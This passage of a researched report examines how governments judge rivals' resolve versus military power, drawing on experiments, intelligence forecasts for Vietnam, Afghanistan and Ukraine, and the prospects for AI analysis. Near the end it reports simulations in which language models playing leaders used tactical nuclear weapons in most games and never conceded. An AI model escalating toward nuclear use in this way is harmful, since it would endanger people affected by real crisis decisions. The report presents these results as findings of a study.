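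The students could see how a penalty affected the person who might have to pay it, but apparently not how it affected that person's opponent. A larger penalty makes player 1's challenge more believable, so a player 2 who resists it should be more resolved on average. But player 1's guesses about player 2 did not differ significantly between the two versions.

Their guesses also changed too little after every move except a challenge, covering between 62% and 77% of the distance from zero to the true average. The shortfall was largest when an opponent gave in. About a third of the guesses in that case were exactly zero, as if the student had learned nothing. This mistake was large by the standards of the game and lost students about 0.36 points on average compared with the best guess.

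Tingley and Wang call this conservatism and connect it with other evidence that people underestimate how closely others' actions are linked to what they privately know. If governments behave the same way, they are probably too slow to conclude that a rival who backs down lacks resolve. Some such caution is sensible in a real crisis, where China could hide an army in Korea to look weak. In the game, players gained nothing by looking weak, because they were anonymous and got new private values each round.

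But the conservative guesses had no bearing on the students' own play. When an opponent declined to make a challenge or gave in, the round was over. When player 2 resisted, player 1's choice depended only on player 1's own private value. The only guess that should have affected a decision was player 2's guess after a challenge, and those guesses were close to correct or slightly too high. So the experiment is weaker evidence that people are slow to revise their judgements in a crisis than its main finding suggests. People may pay more attention when they have to act on what they conclude, a question Tingley and Wang leave open.

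### Costly signals and members of the Knesset

Students and ordinary citizens don't decide whether to go to war, so Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and compared their answers with the public's. They tested both kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sinking costs.

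Both kinds affected how resolved a country looked to both leaders and the public. This is reassuring for research on signals that relies on ordinary participants. It also fits the conjoint experiment, in which the elite group read costly signals much as the American public did. But Yarhi-Milo and colleagues question the usual assumption in signalling theory that all audiences are alike. A signal can raise the average estimate of a country's resolve without convincing the particular leader it was meant for.

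The result for sunk costs needs careful interpretation, because such a signal may show how much a government values the stake but not how willing it is to accept casualties. An observer who concludes that the country is "more resolved" may then expect it to endure a long war, even though the signal may not be evidence that it would accept the casualties.

Governments may also have other reasons for sending such signals. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* says that policymakers rarely cite the logic of sinking costs, and describes the recent evidence on whether costly signals work as mixed. Many real signals don't fit either category neatly. For instance, a government that commits to years of fixed spending on an overseas base hasn't yet sunk most of the cost. An experiment by Tingley and Walter on deterrence and reputation produced evidence that threats can matter even when they cost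 nothing to make, which suggests that words may do more than the standard theory allows.

### Hidden costs and hidden odds

None of these experiments directly compares uncertainty about resolve with uncertainty about power. Tingley and Wang's game does not include odds of victory, and the surveys vary what participants know about a country without giving them a stake to divide. There seems to be no published bargaining experiment that hides the opponent's cost of war from some players and the opponent's chance of winning from others while keeping everything else the same.

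An experiment could use the one-offer example, with two students dividing $20. Student A would keep $13 by making the safe offer. The low offer would earn A an average of $13.20 if student B's secret was its cost of war, but $12 if the secret was its strength. A student who cared only about average earnings would therefore risk the low offer only when the secret was B's cost of war.

In the second version, A has to realise before making the offer that only a strong B will refuse it. If students missed this entirely, they would value the low offer at $13.20 in this version too, and 60% of the pairs would fight, although theory predicts that none will. In the formal models, doubt about power makes a bargainer more careful, but the main reason for this would then not hold in practice.

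A partial mistake would matter less, because with these figures A would have to ignore more than five sixths of what a refusal implies before the gamble looked worthwhile. Tingley and Wang's students missed between a quarter and two fifths of what they should have learned, but they were judging a move they had just seen, and it is probably harder to anticipate what a refusal would mean before it happens. The experiment would also need larger sums or different numbers, since few students would change their behaviour for the 20 cents that separate the two offers in the first version.

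### From the laboratory to a crisis

Tingley and Wang's students earned about $7 each, plus $10 for turning up. Payments this small can show whether people follow the logic of a game, but they can't reproduce the prospect of 50,000 deaths or of losing office. The computer also gave each student a private value, so the game has no equivalent of a leader who hasn't yet made up his mind.

Other research studies what makes people resolved, rather than what makes others think they are. Kertzer's *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017) tested whether attitudes to time and risk help explain why some people persist in a military intervention when others want to leave. Participants' answers suggest that some kinds of people are more sensitive to particular burdens of war. An observer who knows only a country's army, stake and record would miss those differences. But the experiment measured support for interventions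 among members of the public, who don't have to order them.

Leaders also rely on groups of advisers to assess an adversary, as Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025) point out in *Diplomacy by Committee*, a large experiment on how groups interpret costly signals. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, varied the payoffs, group sizes and voting rules, and found departures from the standard equilibrium. Estimates of how individual students misread each other may therefore be a poor guide to how a cabinet misreads a foreign government.

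The surveys have a different weakness that better samples can't fix, which is that leaders and citizens may agree that democracies lack resolve and both be wrong. Their beliefs still matter because, in the bargaining model, A's belief about B determines what A offers, but whether B accepts depends on B's actual resolve. To find out how often beliefs about resolve are correct, researchers have to compare the estimates governments made before or during a war with what their opponents did later.

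## How well governments have judged enemy strength and will to fight

Governments usually keep their estimates of an enemy secret, but some become public later through declassified files or testimony to legislators. A forecast of how a war will go can fail because the forecasters misjudged material power, resolve, or both. These errors are easiest to tell apart in the Vietnam War, where American officials wrote down what they thought would make the enemy stop fighting.

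### The breaking point in Vietnam

The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to stop North Vietnam's Communist government in Hanoi from taking over the South. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, traces American plans to the assumption that Hanoi would give up, at least for a time, once it had suffered enough. The planners thought they could exceed Hanoi's cost tolerance.

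They had a reason to think so, because the United States did not intend to overthrow the North's government, and Hanoi could therefore stop fighting and survive. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 9b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes the sequence officials had in mind. American troops would defeat the enemy's main forces and destroy Hanoi's "will to persist", and South Vietnam's government would then reform itself.

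Some officials estimated when the United States might succeed in Vietnam. In a mid-1965 timetable, General William Westmoreland, the American commander, seemed to predict the enemy's defeat by the end of 1967, though he later disputed this reading. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, saw a fifty-fifty chance of success by 1968. At the end of 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave the same odds for early 1967.

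They could point to Greece, Malaya and the Philippines, where Communist guerrillas had faded away, and to Korea, where the Communist side had accepted an armistice that left it roughly where it started. McNamara also accepted a CIA assessment that Hanoi would probably change its strategy for a while under damaging attack, provided it saw no hope of simply outlasting the United States. Forecasting Hanoi's resolve therefore required a forecast of American resolve as well.

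The Americans and South Vietnamese inflicted enormous losses. The official American count of Communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765. Mueller considers this much too high, partly because officers had an incentive to exaggerate and often counted dead civilians as soldiers, and suggests 500,000 to 600,000. North Vietnam's General Giap agreed with a figure of half a million when an interviewer put it to him in 1969. Mueller's estimate is still rough, and *The War in Numbers* (2025) treats most statistics of the war, except those for American troops and casualties, as problematic.

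Mueller compared these deaths with the population of about 20 million on the Communist side before the war, which gives a death rate of 2.5% to 3%. At that rate, the United States would have lost about 5 to 6 million people, rather than the 46,500 or so Americans who died in battle. He then compared the rate with those of other countries, using Singer and Small's catalogue of 100 international wars since 1816.

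| Side | War | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population | How the war ended for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Chaco War | 5.6% | Won |
| Soviet Union | Second World War | 4.4% | Won |
| Germany | Second World War | 4.4% | Defeated and occupied |
| France | First World War | 3.3% | Won |
| Bolivia | Chaco War | 3.2% | Lost |
| Vietnamese Communists | Vietnam War | 2.5% to 3% | Won |
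| Germany | First World War | 2.7% | Lost |
| Britain | First World War | 2.0% | Won |
| Japan | Second World War | 1.4% | Surrendered |
| China and North Korea together | Korean War | Under 0.2% | Accepted an armistice |

Hardly any of the hundreds of participants in those wars lost as much as 2%, and most that did were fighting for their existence in one of the world wars. Mueller concluded that American officials made a reasonable mistake about Hanoi.

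The comparison supports this less well than it appears to, because a country's death rate shows its breaking point only if deaths made it stop. Germany stopped in 1945 because foreign armies had overrun it. The winners in the table never broke, so their losses show only that they could bear at least that much. The United States, for example, lost 0.3% of its population in the Second World War, but we can't tell from that how much more it would have borne. Most wars end before either side has suffered as heavily as the Vietnamese Communists did, so few cases show what happens when an enemy does. Korea is a better precedent, because the Communists there settled while they could still fight.

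The rate also depends on whom one counts. Mueller added about 4 million southerners to the North's population, assuming they were loyal to Hanoi. If one counts only the North as the Communist side, the rate rises to between 3.1% and 3.8%. With Guenter Lewy's lower estimate of 444,000 deaths and Mueller's population, it falls to 2.2%. All these rates are well above Japan's, so Mueller's main finding still holds.

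In Rosen's study of 40 wars, which Mueller cites, the side that was stronger but less willing to suffer losses won about 60% of the time. By that standard, a fifty-fifty forecast was not foolish, and a single defeat can't prove it wrong.

### What the CIA expected of Hanoi, and of Washington

The CIA's *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist* (August 1966) considered separately whether the Communists could go on fighting and whether they would. It estimated that they would lose 105,000 to 120,000 people in the South that year, counting the dead, captured, seriously wounded and deserters. But 107,000 to 115,000 physically fit young men reached draft age in North Vietnam every year, so the North could replace nearly all of these losses even if the southern guerrillas found no recruits.

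Some American commanders apparently thought they could severely deplete the enemy's supply of young men, but Defense Department analysts found this physically impossible. Attrition could therefore succeed only by changing the minds of leaders in Hanoi. The commanders' error was about power rather than resolve, and they could have corrected it with simple arithmetic.

Although military power is easier to count than resolve, the CIA was less sure of the size of the enemy's forces. It listed about 110,000 irregular fighters in the South but warned that new documents might require a drastic increase.

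On resolve, the analysts judged that no pressure they could identify would force a major change in Communist strategy over the next eight to nine months. Morale had declined since mid-1965, but not enough to affect how Communist units fought. The analysts thought Hanoi would probably reconsider its strategy by late spring 1967 if the pressure continued and events gave the Communists no encouragement. If Hanoi then decided that its current course was no longer worthwhile, they thought it would most likely try to negotiate.

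This forecast was right that Hanoi would keep fighting, but the rest of it was less accurate. The major change came in January 1968, when the Communists launched the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks across the South. Less than two weeks earlier, the CIA's *Alternative Interpretations of Hanoi's Intentions* (1968) had set out several plausible readings of what Hanoi wanted and warned that the evidence could not settle which was correct.

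Intelligence analysts have sometimes avoided forecasting resolve. In the CIA's *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for fighting in South Vietnam*, analysts judged that the Communists could sustain a war of attrition for at least another year. They added that Hanoi's decision to do so would also depend on political considerations that the estimate did not cover.

Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, argues that the agency's analysts continually doubted whether heavier military pressure alone could win the war. The CIA published this history of its own performance, which is a reason for some caution. Its analysts were also not always pessimistic, as the more hopeful assessment that McNamara accepted in 1965 shows. Still, the 1966 memorandum is good evidence that some people in Washington foresaw Hanoi's persistence.

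Of the judgements in that memorandum, the one about American resolve has held up worst. France gave up its war in Vietnam in 1954 because the war had become politically intolerable at home, although its army there remained largely intact. The CIA thought this experience led Hanoi to overrate the opposition to the new war within the United States and to draw "invalid parallels" with France. The analysts may have been right about how strong that opposition was in 1966, but Hanoi better predicted how the Americans would behave. After Tet, President Johnson stopped increasing the number of troops, and American combat forces later went home.

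In a reply published with Mueller's article, Richard Betts attributed the outcome to unequal stakes. Hanoi saw the South as part of its own country, so its desire for unification may have been close to absolute. Washington's commitment came from a general policy of containing Communism, and Southeast Asia was not the most important place to apply it. In the bargaining model, valuing the stake highly reduced Hanoi's relative cost of war, even though the Communists were dying in far greater numbers.

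An analyst in 1965 could perhaps have reached this conclusion by asking which side cared more about governing Vietnam. But Mueller considered that goal far from central to North Vietnam's survival as a nation, and Hanoi had accepted a partition in 1954. The evidence about what each side had at stake was therefore mixed before the war tested their resolve.

Betts also doubted that "breaking point" was the right term. He thought both sides had bending points, at which they changed their plans without abandoning their aims. After Tet, the Communists avoided large battles and waited for the Americans to withdraw. In 1973, they accepted a peace agreement that delayed their victory. The amount of pain each side would tolerate depended on how close to success it thought it was, so no single number could have described Hanoi's resolve for the whole war.

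### The Gulf War of 1991

American forecasters made the opposite error before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had a large army with eight years' experience of fighting Iran, and their forecasts of American deaths ranged from several hundred to many thousands. Fewer than 150 Americans died in battle.

American officials overrated Iraq's army, which was mainly a mistake about power. In the bargaining model, such a mistake affects the expected losses from war as well as the expected odds of victory. Few of these officials doubted that the coalition would win, but they expected winning to bring heavier losses than it did, so war looked less attractive than it turned out to be.

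According to Iraq's transcript of a meeting in July 1990, Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. The American public might well have turned against a war with that many deaths, but the Gulf War never tested his forecast about American resolve because Iraq's army could not inflict them. Correctly estimating how many deaths an enemy will tolerate is of little use to a government that overestimates its own ability to inflict them.

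The coalition also faced less determined resistance than it had feared, and tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers surrendered. Many had spent weeks under bombing, often cut off from supplies, so their surrender in February 1991 doesn't show how hard they would have fought in January.

### Six months, ninety days, four days

The Afghan government collapsed faster in 2021 than in any official American estimate. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (*Worldwide Threats*, 2022), Senator Angus King said officials had repeatedly testified that the government would last six months or a year after American troops left. On 11 August 2021, an American defence official, citing intelligence, told reporters that the Taliban might take Kabul within 90 days. They took it four days later, about two weeks before the last American troops departed.

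Senators at that hearing disagreed about what kind of mistake this was. King said American intelligence had overestimated the Afghans' will to fight. Tim Kaine treated it as an overestimate of the Afghan army's strength. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, acknowledged a problem with the assessment of Afghan forces but adopted neither description.

Both are partly true. The Afghan army had relied on American air strikes, and on foreign contractors to keep its own aircraft flying. It lost most of this support in 2021, so it was weaker than a count of its soldiers and equipment suggested. Its members also had reason to expect defeat, because the United States had agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw, in talks that did not include the Afghan government.

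An army can collapse in this situation even if its members care deeply about winning. Suppose each garrison commander would hold out if he expected at least half of the other garrisons to do the same. The commanders all fight if they are confident in each other, but they all surrender if a few surrenders persuade them that most of the others are about to give up. Their determination is the same in both cases, but they expect different things of each other. A forecaster who had measured every commander's determination correctly could still be wrong by months about when Kabul would fall, because a small event could switch the army from fighting to surrendering.

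Officials can also correctly expect a side to lose but misjudge how long its defeat will take. Those who gave the Afghan government six months already thought it would probably lose, but their error about timing mattered a great deal to those planning an evacuation.

### Three days to Kyiv

Six months after Kabul fell, the same intelligence agencies had to judge how Ukraine would fare against a Russian invasion. King recalled testimony that Kyiv would fall in three or four days and the war would last about two weeks. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told the hearing in May 2022 that Russia had also expected to win quickly, before the United States and its allies could give Ukraine meaningful military help.

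American officials gave different accounts of where they had gone wrong. According to the Washington Examiner's *Botched assessment of Ukraine's will to fight mirrors Afghan intel failures*, Haines told a hearing in March 2022 that the agencies had correctly judged that Putin was underestimating Ukrainian resistance, but had done less well at predicting the Russian military's own problems. The Associated Press' *U.S. misjudged Ukraine's will to fight Russia, officials admit* (2022) reported that Berrier said he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because he thought they were less prepared than they should have been. He called this "a bad assessment on my part".

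Two months later, Berrier told King that the intelligence agencies had never jointly assessed that the Ukrainians lacked the will to fight. He said the assessments had concerned their capacity to fight, given the size of the Russian force on the border. King replied that nobody had assessed that they did have the will, either. Berrier's statements in March and May are compatible if he was describing his own judgement in March and the agencies' joint view in May. But he had inferred poor will from poor preparation, much as participants in the survey experiments used military capabilities to judge resolve.

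If Haines's account is right, the largest error was about Russian power. According to Berrier, outsiders could see two decades of reform and Russian operations in Chechnya, Georgia, Ukraine and Syria, but not that the military was a "hollow force" with poor leadership training, ineffective doctrine and no proper corps of sergeants. By May, Ukraine had killed eight to ten Russian generals. Berrier agreed with a senator's suggestion that Russia lost so many because generals had to go to the front to make sure junior leaders carried out their orders.

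The agencies also knew less about Ukraine, the country they were trying to help, than about Russia. Haines said in May that the United States probably had more insight into the Russian side than the Ukrainian one, and Berrier told King that his analysts had been "really focused on the Russian forces". Agencies understandably spy more on an enemy than on a partner, but forecasting a war between them requires good information about both.

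The same officials made better forecasts in May 2022, when their agencies had more than ten weeks of battles to learn from. Berrier expected a prolonged stalemate if neither side changed what it was doing. Haines doubted that the fighting in the eastern region of Donbas would effectively end the war, and judged that Russia could not extend its control along the coast past Odesa without some form of mobilisation. Russia ordered a partial mobilisation that September and did not take Odesa. Ukraine recaptured a good deal of land that autumn, so the forecast of a stalemate was not entirely right, but it was much closer than the earlier forecast of two weeks.

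Haines also said that Putin probably believed Russia could endure more than its adversaries and was counting on American and European resolve to weaken as food and energy prices rose. Hanoi had similarly counted on Americans losing patience.

### What a poll could have added

Before the invasion, pollsters asked Ukrainians whether they would resist, and the results were public. Such polls are attractive evidence because they measure willingness to resist before the war, so the measure isn't inferred from the war's outcome.

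They might not have improved the forecast about Kyiv much. Suppose an analyst thinks the city's chance of falling quickly depends on how hard the Ukrainians resist and whether the Russian army is as good as it looks. The percentages in this example are invented.

| | Russian army as good as it looks | Russian army hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainians resist hard | 70% | 10% |
| Ukrainians resist little | 95% | 60% |

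The analyst starts by putting the chance of hard resistance at 50% and the chance that the Russian army is as good as it looks at 80%. Kyiv then has a 73% chance of falling quickly. That chance drops to 64% if a poll persuades the analyst that hard resistance is 80% likely, and to 35% if the analyst instead learns that the Russian army is weaker than it looks. With both pieces of information, it drops to 20%.

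In this example, good evidence about Ukrainians' will to fight improves the forecast but still leaves a quick Russian victory more likely than not. The poll is more useful to someone who already knows the Russian army is weak. This fits Haines's account, in which the agencies expected serious resistance but still overestimated Russia's chances.

The polls would have been more useful for forecasting what would happen if Kyiv fell, because an occupying army also has to control the population. If a third of about 30 million adults said they would take up arms and only one in twenty of them did, that would still be 500,000 people, far more than the force Russia had assembled on the border. Russia planned for little resistance, so its leaders may have had more to learn from such a poll than the Americans did.

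A poll is still a poor measure of what people will do under fire. A respondent risks nothing by saying yes, and a patriotic one may do so without thinking about the consequences. Others may say no and change their minds when an invader reaches their town. For some decisions, the wrong people are surveyed. Whether a brigade holds its position depends on its soldiers and officers, and whether a government continues the war depends on a few leaders. King thought that American intelligence had missed both President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's leadership and the will of his people.

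Ukrainians told pollsters before the invasion that they would resist, and they did. But this is only one case. To know how far to trust such answers, a forecaster would need polls from many countries that later faced invasion, including some that gave up quickly.

### RAND's interviews and checklists

During the Vietnam War, RAND tried to assess the enemy's will to fight. Mueller describes a series of RAND studies by a researcher named Kellen, which included long interviews with prisoners from North Vietnam and from the Viet Cong, the Communist fighters of the South. Kellen found that their morale was higher than that of German soldiers in the Second World War or Chinese soldiers in Korea. They recovered quickly from defeats and believed in final victory, although their leaders kept telling them that the war would be long. In 1972 he wrote that he could not see how anyone might break their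 morale.

Kellen found little commitment to Communism among the prisoners. He attributed their strength to a uniform belief in their cause, hatred of the United States, and a conviction that they could not lose. In the bargaining model, that conviction is an estimate of the odds of winning, not part of resolve.

Prisoners are not a random sample of an army. The Americans captured few North Vietnamese soldiers, and no unit ever surrendered as a whole. If the soldiers who let themselves be captured were less determined than the rest, Kellen's findings understate the army's determination. But prisoners might also exaggerate their confidence out of pride, which an interviewer can't easily detect. The findings also concern soldiers, who do not decide when a war ends.

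RAND's more recent research covers governments' will to fight in *National Will to Fight* and military units' will to fight in *Will to Fight*. Assessing the two separately would have helped analysts in 2021 and 2022, because even a perfect assessment of every brigade would not have told them what the president would do. President Ashraf Ghani left Afghanistan when the Taliban reached Kabul, while President Volodymyr Zelenskyy stayed in Kyiv when Russian troops approached.

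A list of variables like RAND's can stop analysts from forgetting something important, as Berrier's analysts did when they concentrated on Russian forces. Getting a probability from the list is harder, because analysts have to decide how much each variable matters, and the evidence for that comes from past wars in which many of them changed at once. When corruption, poor leadership and the loss of an ally all precede a collapse, analysts can't tell from that case which of them would have been enough to cause it.

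The intelligence agencies have been looking for better methods. Haines told King that the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the agencies, was examining both will to fight and capacity, and that both were quite challenging to analyse.

### What hindsight hides

Legislators hold hearings about intelligence failures, which can make failures better known than successes. Suppose an agency assesses the will to fight in 40 conflicts and is right about 32. If all 8 errors become famous but only 2 of the successes do, someone who knows only the famous cases will think the agency is right 20% of the time instead of 80%. The CIA's correct forecast in 1966 that Hanoi would persist for at least eight months is much less well known than the generals' optimism.

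It is impossible to calculate from these four wars how often governments misjudge resolve, or whether they misjudge it more often than power, because of how the wars were chosen. Mueller chose Vietnam because the Communists' losses were so unusual. Afghanistan and Ukraine were discussed together in 2022 because the forecasts for both had failed. A fair test would begin with every estimate an agency made over some period, including those about crises that never became wars, and only then look at the outcomes.

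The famous errors have gone in both directions. American officials underestimated their enemy's resolve in Vietnam and, by Berrier's account, their partner's in Ukraine, but they overestimated their ally's in Afghanistan. A rule such as "expect more resistance than you would from the numbers alone" would have helped in Vietnam and Ukraine but made the error in Afghanistan worse.

Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. A government that expects an ally to collapse may withhold weapons, which makes the collapse more likely and the forecast seem correct. If Kyiv had fallen in three days, few people would have asked whether the prediction had contributed to it. King argued that with a better estimate of Ukraine's prospects, the United States could have done more to help it earlier.

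An army may collapse because it cares less about the stake or because it sees less chance of winning. Observers who see only the surrender cannot tell which, but they tend to conclude that the army lacked the will to fight. If a side's ally leaves and its chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.05, for example, it would give up after an eighth of the losses it would have borne before, even though it values the stake just as much.

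Supply shortages can also make it hard to tell a lack of will from a lack of military power. Some Afghan commandos reportedly fought until they ran out of ammunition and then surrendered. A count of the units that surrendered in 2021 would group them with garrisons that never fired a shot.

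## Whether AI analysis of public data could estimate resolve

Checklists like RAND's leave analysts to decide how much weight each variable gets. A machine-learning system could estimate those weights from past cases and read far more than any group of analysts. A good deal of public evidence bears on a government's resolve, including speeches, opinion polls, budgets, past conduct and reactions to losses. The difficulty is turning that evidence into a probability that anyone can check.

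### What public data contain

Public data offer evidence about a government's resolve. Years of spending on roads, schools and garrisons in a disputed province suggest how much the government values the territory. Polls and the public response to earlier casualties suggest how much further losses would hurt. Before Russia's 2022 invasion, for example, polls correctly showed that many Ukrainians would resist.

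Officials miss some of this evidence because they have too little time. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, counted 172 meetings of the US National Security Council between 1958 and November 1963, a period when a dispute over Berlin threatened to become a nuclear war. Only 13 explicitly discussed Berlin or Germany. From 1958 to 1963, the American service that translated foreign broadcasts and press releases recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items about Berlin, far more than a senior official could read.

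AI now lets analysts do this kind of reading with much less effort. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarises public and commercial data and answers questions about them. Such a system could reduce the kind of neglect that Berrier described in 2022 in the case of Ukraine. It could also look for slow changes that people tend to overlook, such as a shift over ten years in how a leader talks about a province, or falling support for a war in the towns that have lost the most soldiers.

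### A machine reading of the Berlin crisis

Katagiri and Min used a computer to measure expressions of resolve in more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis. The Soviet Union was trying to force the United States, Britain and France out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. The documents included White House papers, translations of Soviet public statements, and American telegrams recording what Soviet officials said in private.

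The researchers divided the documents into almost 37,000 passages of up to 300 words. They read about 1,900 of these themselves and marked whether each one expressed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. A statistical model learned from these labels which words were associated with such willingness, then estimated the probability that each remaining passage expressed it. The researchers also used newspaper reports to list 91 hostile actions, most of which involved stopping or holding military convoys.

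They then compared these signals, week by week, with the number of White House papers that expressed concern about Soviet resolve. A hostile action raised that number by about 5% to 16%, depending on the calculation. A private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 2% to 8%. Public threats had no reliable effect.

The study measures what the White House believed and has no measure of how far the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would really have gone. The White House may have ignored public statements that contained useful information, so the result may be less discouraging than it looks for estimating resolve from such statements.

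In his first ultimatum, in November 1958, Khrushchev publicly gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, and by the following May he had withdrawn the demand. Katagiri and Min cite a historian who concluded from Soviet documents that the declaration was "ninety percent improvisation". A system trained to find threats would correctly label the ultimatum a threat, but the label would reveal little about whether Khrushchev would fight.

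Public statements were also less consistent than private ones, which Katagiri and Min attribute to governments addressing multiple audiences at once. Public actions can be just as ambiguous. In October 1973, the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve, but many Soviet leaders concluded that the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

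The study also provides some evidence that a computer, by reading everything, can draw attention to events that historians have passed over. In August 1962, Peter Fechter, a young East German, was fatally shot while trying to cross the Berlin Wall. Many histories of the crisis leave out his death, but the measure based on private telegrams rose enormously at the time.

### Few cases and fewer answers

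Statistical prediction works best when there are many similar cases to learn from. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of a book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, makes the related point that data are useful only for particular predictions. For instance, records of how people drive electric cars are a poor guide to how soldiers drive tanks. Crises differ from one another at least as much, so a country's conduct in a colonial dispute may be little help in predicting what it would do against a nuclear-armed neighbour.

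A small number of cases also makes it hard to tell whether a system works. Suppose researchers find 30 comparable crises and a system correctly forecasts who would stand firm in 24 of them, or 80%. Its true accuracy could still plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

In many crises, nobody learns whether B is tough. Both types accept the safe offer, so A can find out only by making the low one. Suppose governments make safe offers to the 50 rivals that look fierce and low offers to the 50 that look mild. They then learn only which of the mild-looking rivals are tough, and a system trained on those cases has no evidence about whether rivals that look fierce are more likely to be tough.

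Past crises are a particularly poor test of language models, the AI systems behind most chatbots, because the text these models are trained on includes accounts of how the crises ended. A model that "forecasts" that Britain would fight for the Falklands may just be repeating those accounts. A fair test has to use events that happened after the training text was written.

Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem by asking people and AI systems for the probabilities of future events. But an overall score usually mixes questions about wars with questions about other subjects, such as elections and prices, and even a score for geopolitical questions may reveal little about skill at judging resolve. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are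 better. The table below assumes 100 questions, each about whether a different pair of rivals will go to war this year, and that two pairs do.

| What the forecaster knows | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% for every pair | 0.250 |
| How rare wars are | 2% for every pair | 0.020 |
| Which crises are dangerous | 40% for five pairs, including the two that fight, and 0% for the rest | 0.012 |

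Most of the improvement in the score comes from knowing that wars are rare, which takes no insight into any government. Identifying the dangerous crises is far more useful but improves the score by only 0.008. Gartzke argued that governments already allow for public facts in the terms they offer, so this step is probably also the hardest. A forecaster might identify those crises from military power, without estimating resolve.

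A better test of resolve would be whether a government will reject a particular offer, or keep fighting after a given number of deaths. Most of these questions would never be answered, because nobody would make the offer or deaths would not reach that number.

### Imitated leaders and simulated crises

*CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The Star, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times) describes a CIA AI tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool helps with the agency's older work of writing profiles that can predict how leaders will behave.

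The article gives no figures for how often the virtual leaders are right. They might be useful even if they predict badly, since an analyst could use one to rehearse a negotiation or find an argument she had overlooked. But a virtual leader based mainly on speeches would tend to reproduce the real leader's bluffs. The agency could test the chatbots by recording their answers before real decisions and comparing them with what the leaders did.

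In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) could check forecasts more easily because AI systems played both sides. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne ranked the possible actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the numbers.

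On average, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. On this scale, nuclear signalling starts at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. Payne considers the forecasts generally accurate, but some were badly wrong when a deadline was close.

Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

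Claude had inferred resolve from past conduct, and the inference failed when the situation changed. This fits Kertzer's view that resolve depends on the situation as well as on temperament. The evidence is limited because there were few games and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways.

The models also rated each other's resolve. GPT-5.2's opponents rated it "highly credible" 51% of the time, versus 46% for Claude and 26% for Gemini. But "resolve" in these ratings meant following through on stated objectives, and GPT-5.2 was often credible because it reliably held back. An agency that used these ratings without checking the definition might mistake a cautious government for one that would fight.

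The simulations don't test whether AI can estimate a real government's resolve from public data. They may also be a poor guide to when governments yield, because no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, while no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says researchers need to calibrate such simulations against human reasoning.

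Payne also cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. If newer models share this weakness, virtual versions of different leaders may behave similarly.

### When a better forecast leads to war

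Even a system that estimated resolve well would not always make war less likely. In the one-offer example with hidden resolve, A risks making the low offer only if it thinks the chance that B is tough is below 0.625. A's original estimate was 0.60, so it made the low offer, and war followed 60% of the time.

Suppose AI analysis changes A's estimate of the probability that B is tough to either 0.90 or 0.15. If A's original estimate of 0.60 was right on average, the analysis must produce 0.90 in 60% of cases and 0.15 in 40%. At 0.90, A makes the safe offer and there is no war. At 0.15, A makes the low offer, and 15% of the time B is tough and fights. The overall chance of war is 0.4 × 0.15, or 6%.

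If A's initial estimate had been 0.70, A would have made the safe offer without any analysis, and there would have been no war. If analysis moved that estimate to either 0.90 or 0.15, it would fall to 0.15 about 27% of the time. A would then gamble, so the overall chance of war would be 0.27 × 0.15, or about 4%.

| A's original estimate | Chance of war without analysis | Chance of war with analysis | A's average share without analysis | A's average share with analysis |
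|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 6% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 4% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

(The analysis in the second row makes slightly different errors from the one in the first. With the same error rates, A's estimate would change from 0.70 to about 0.93 or 0.22, and the chance of war would be 7%.)

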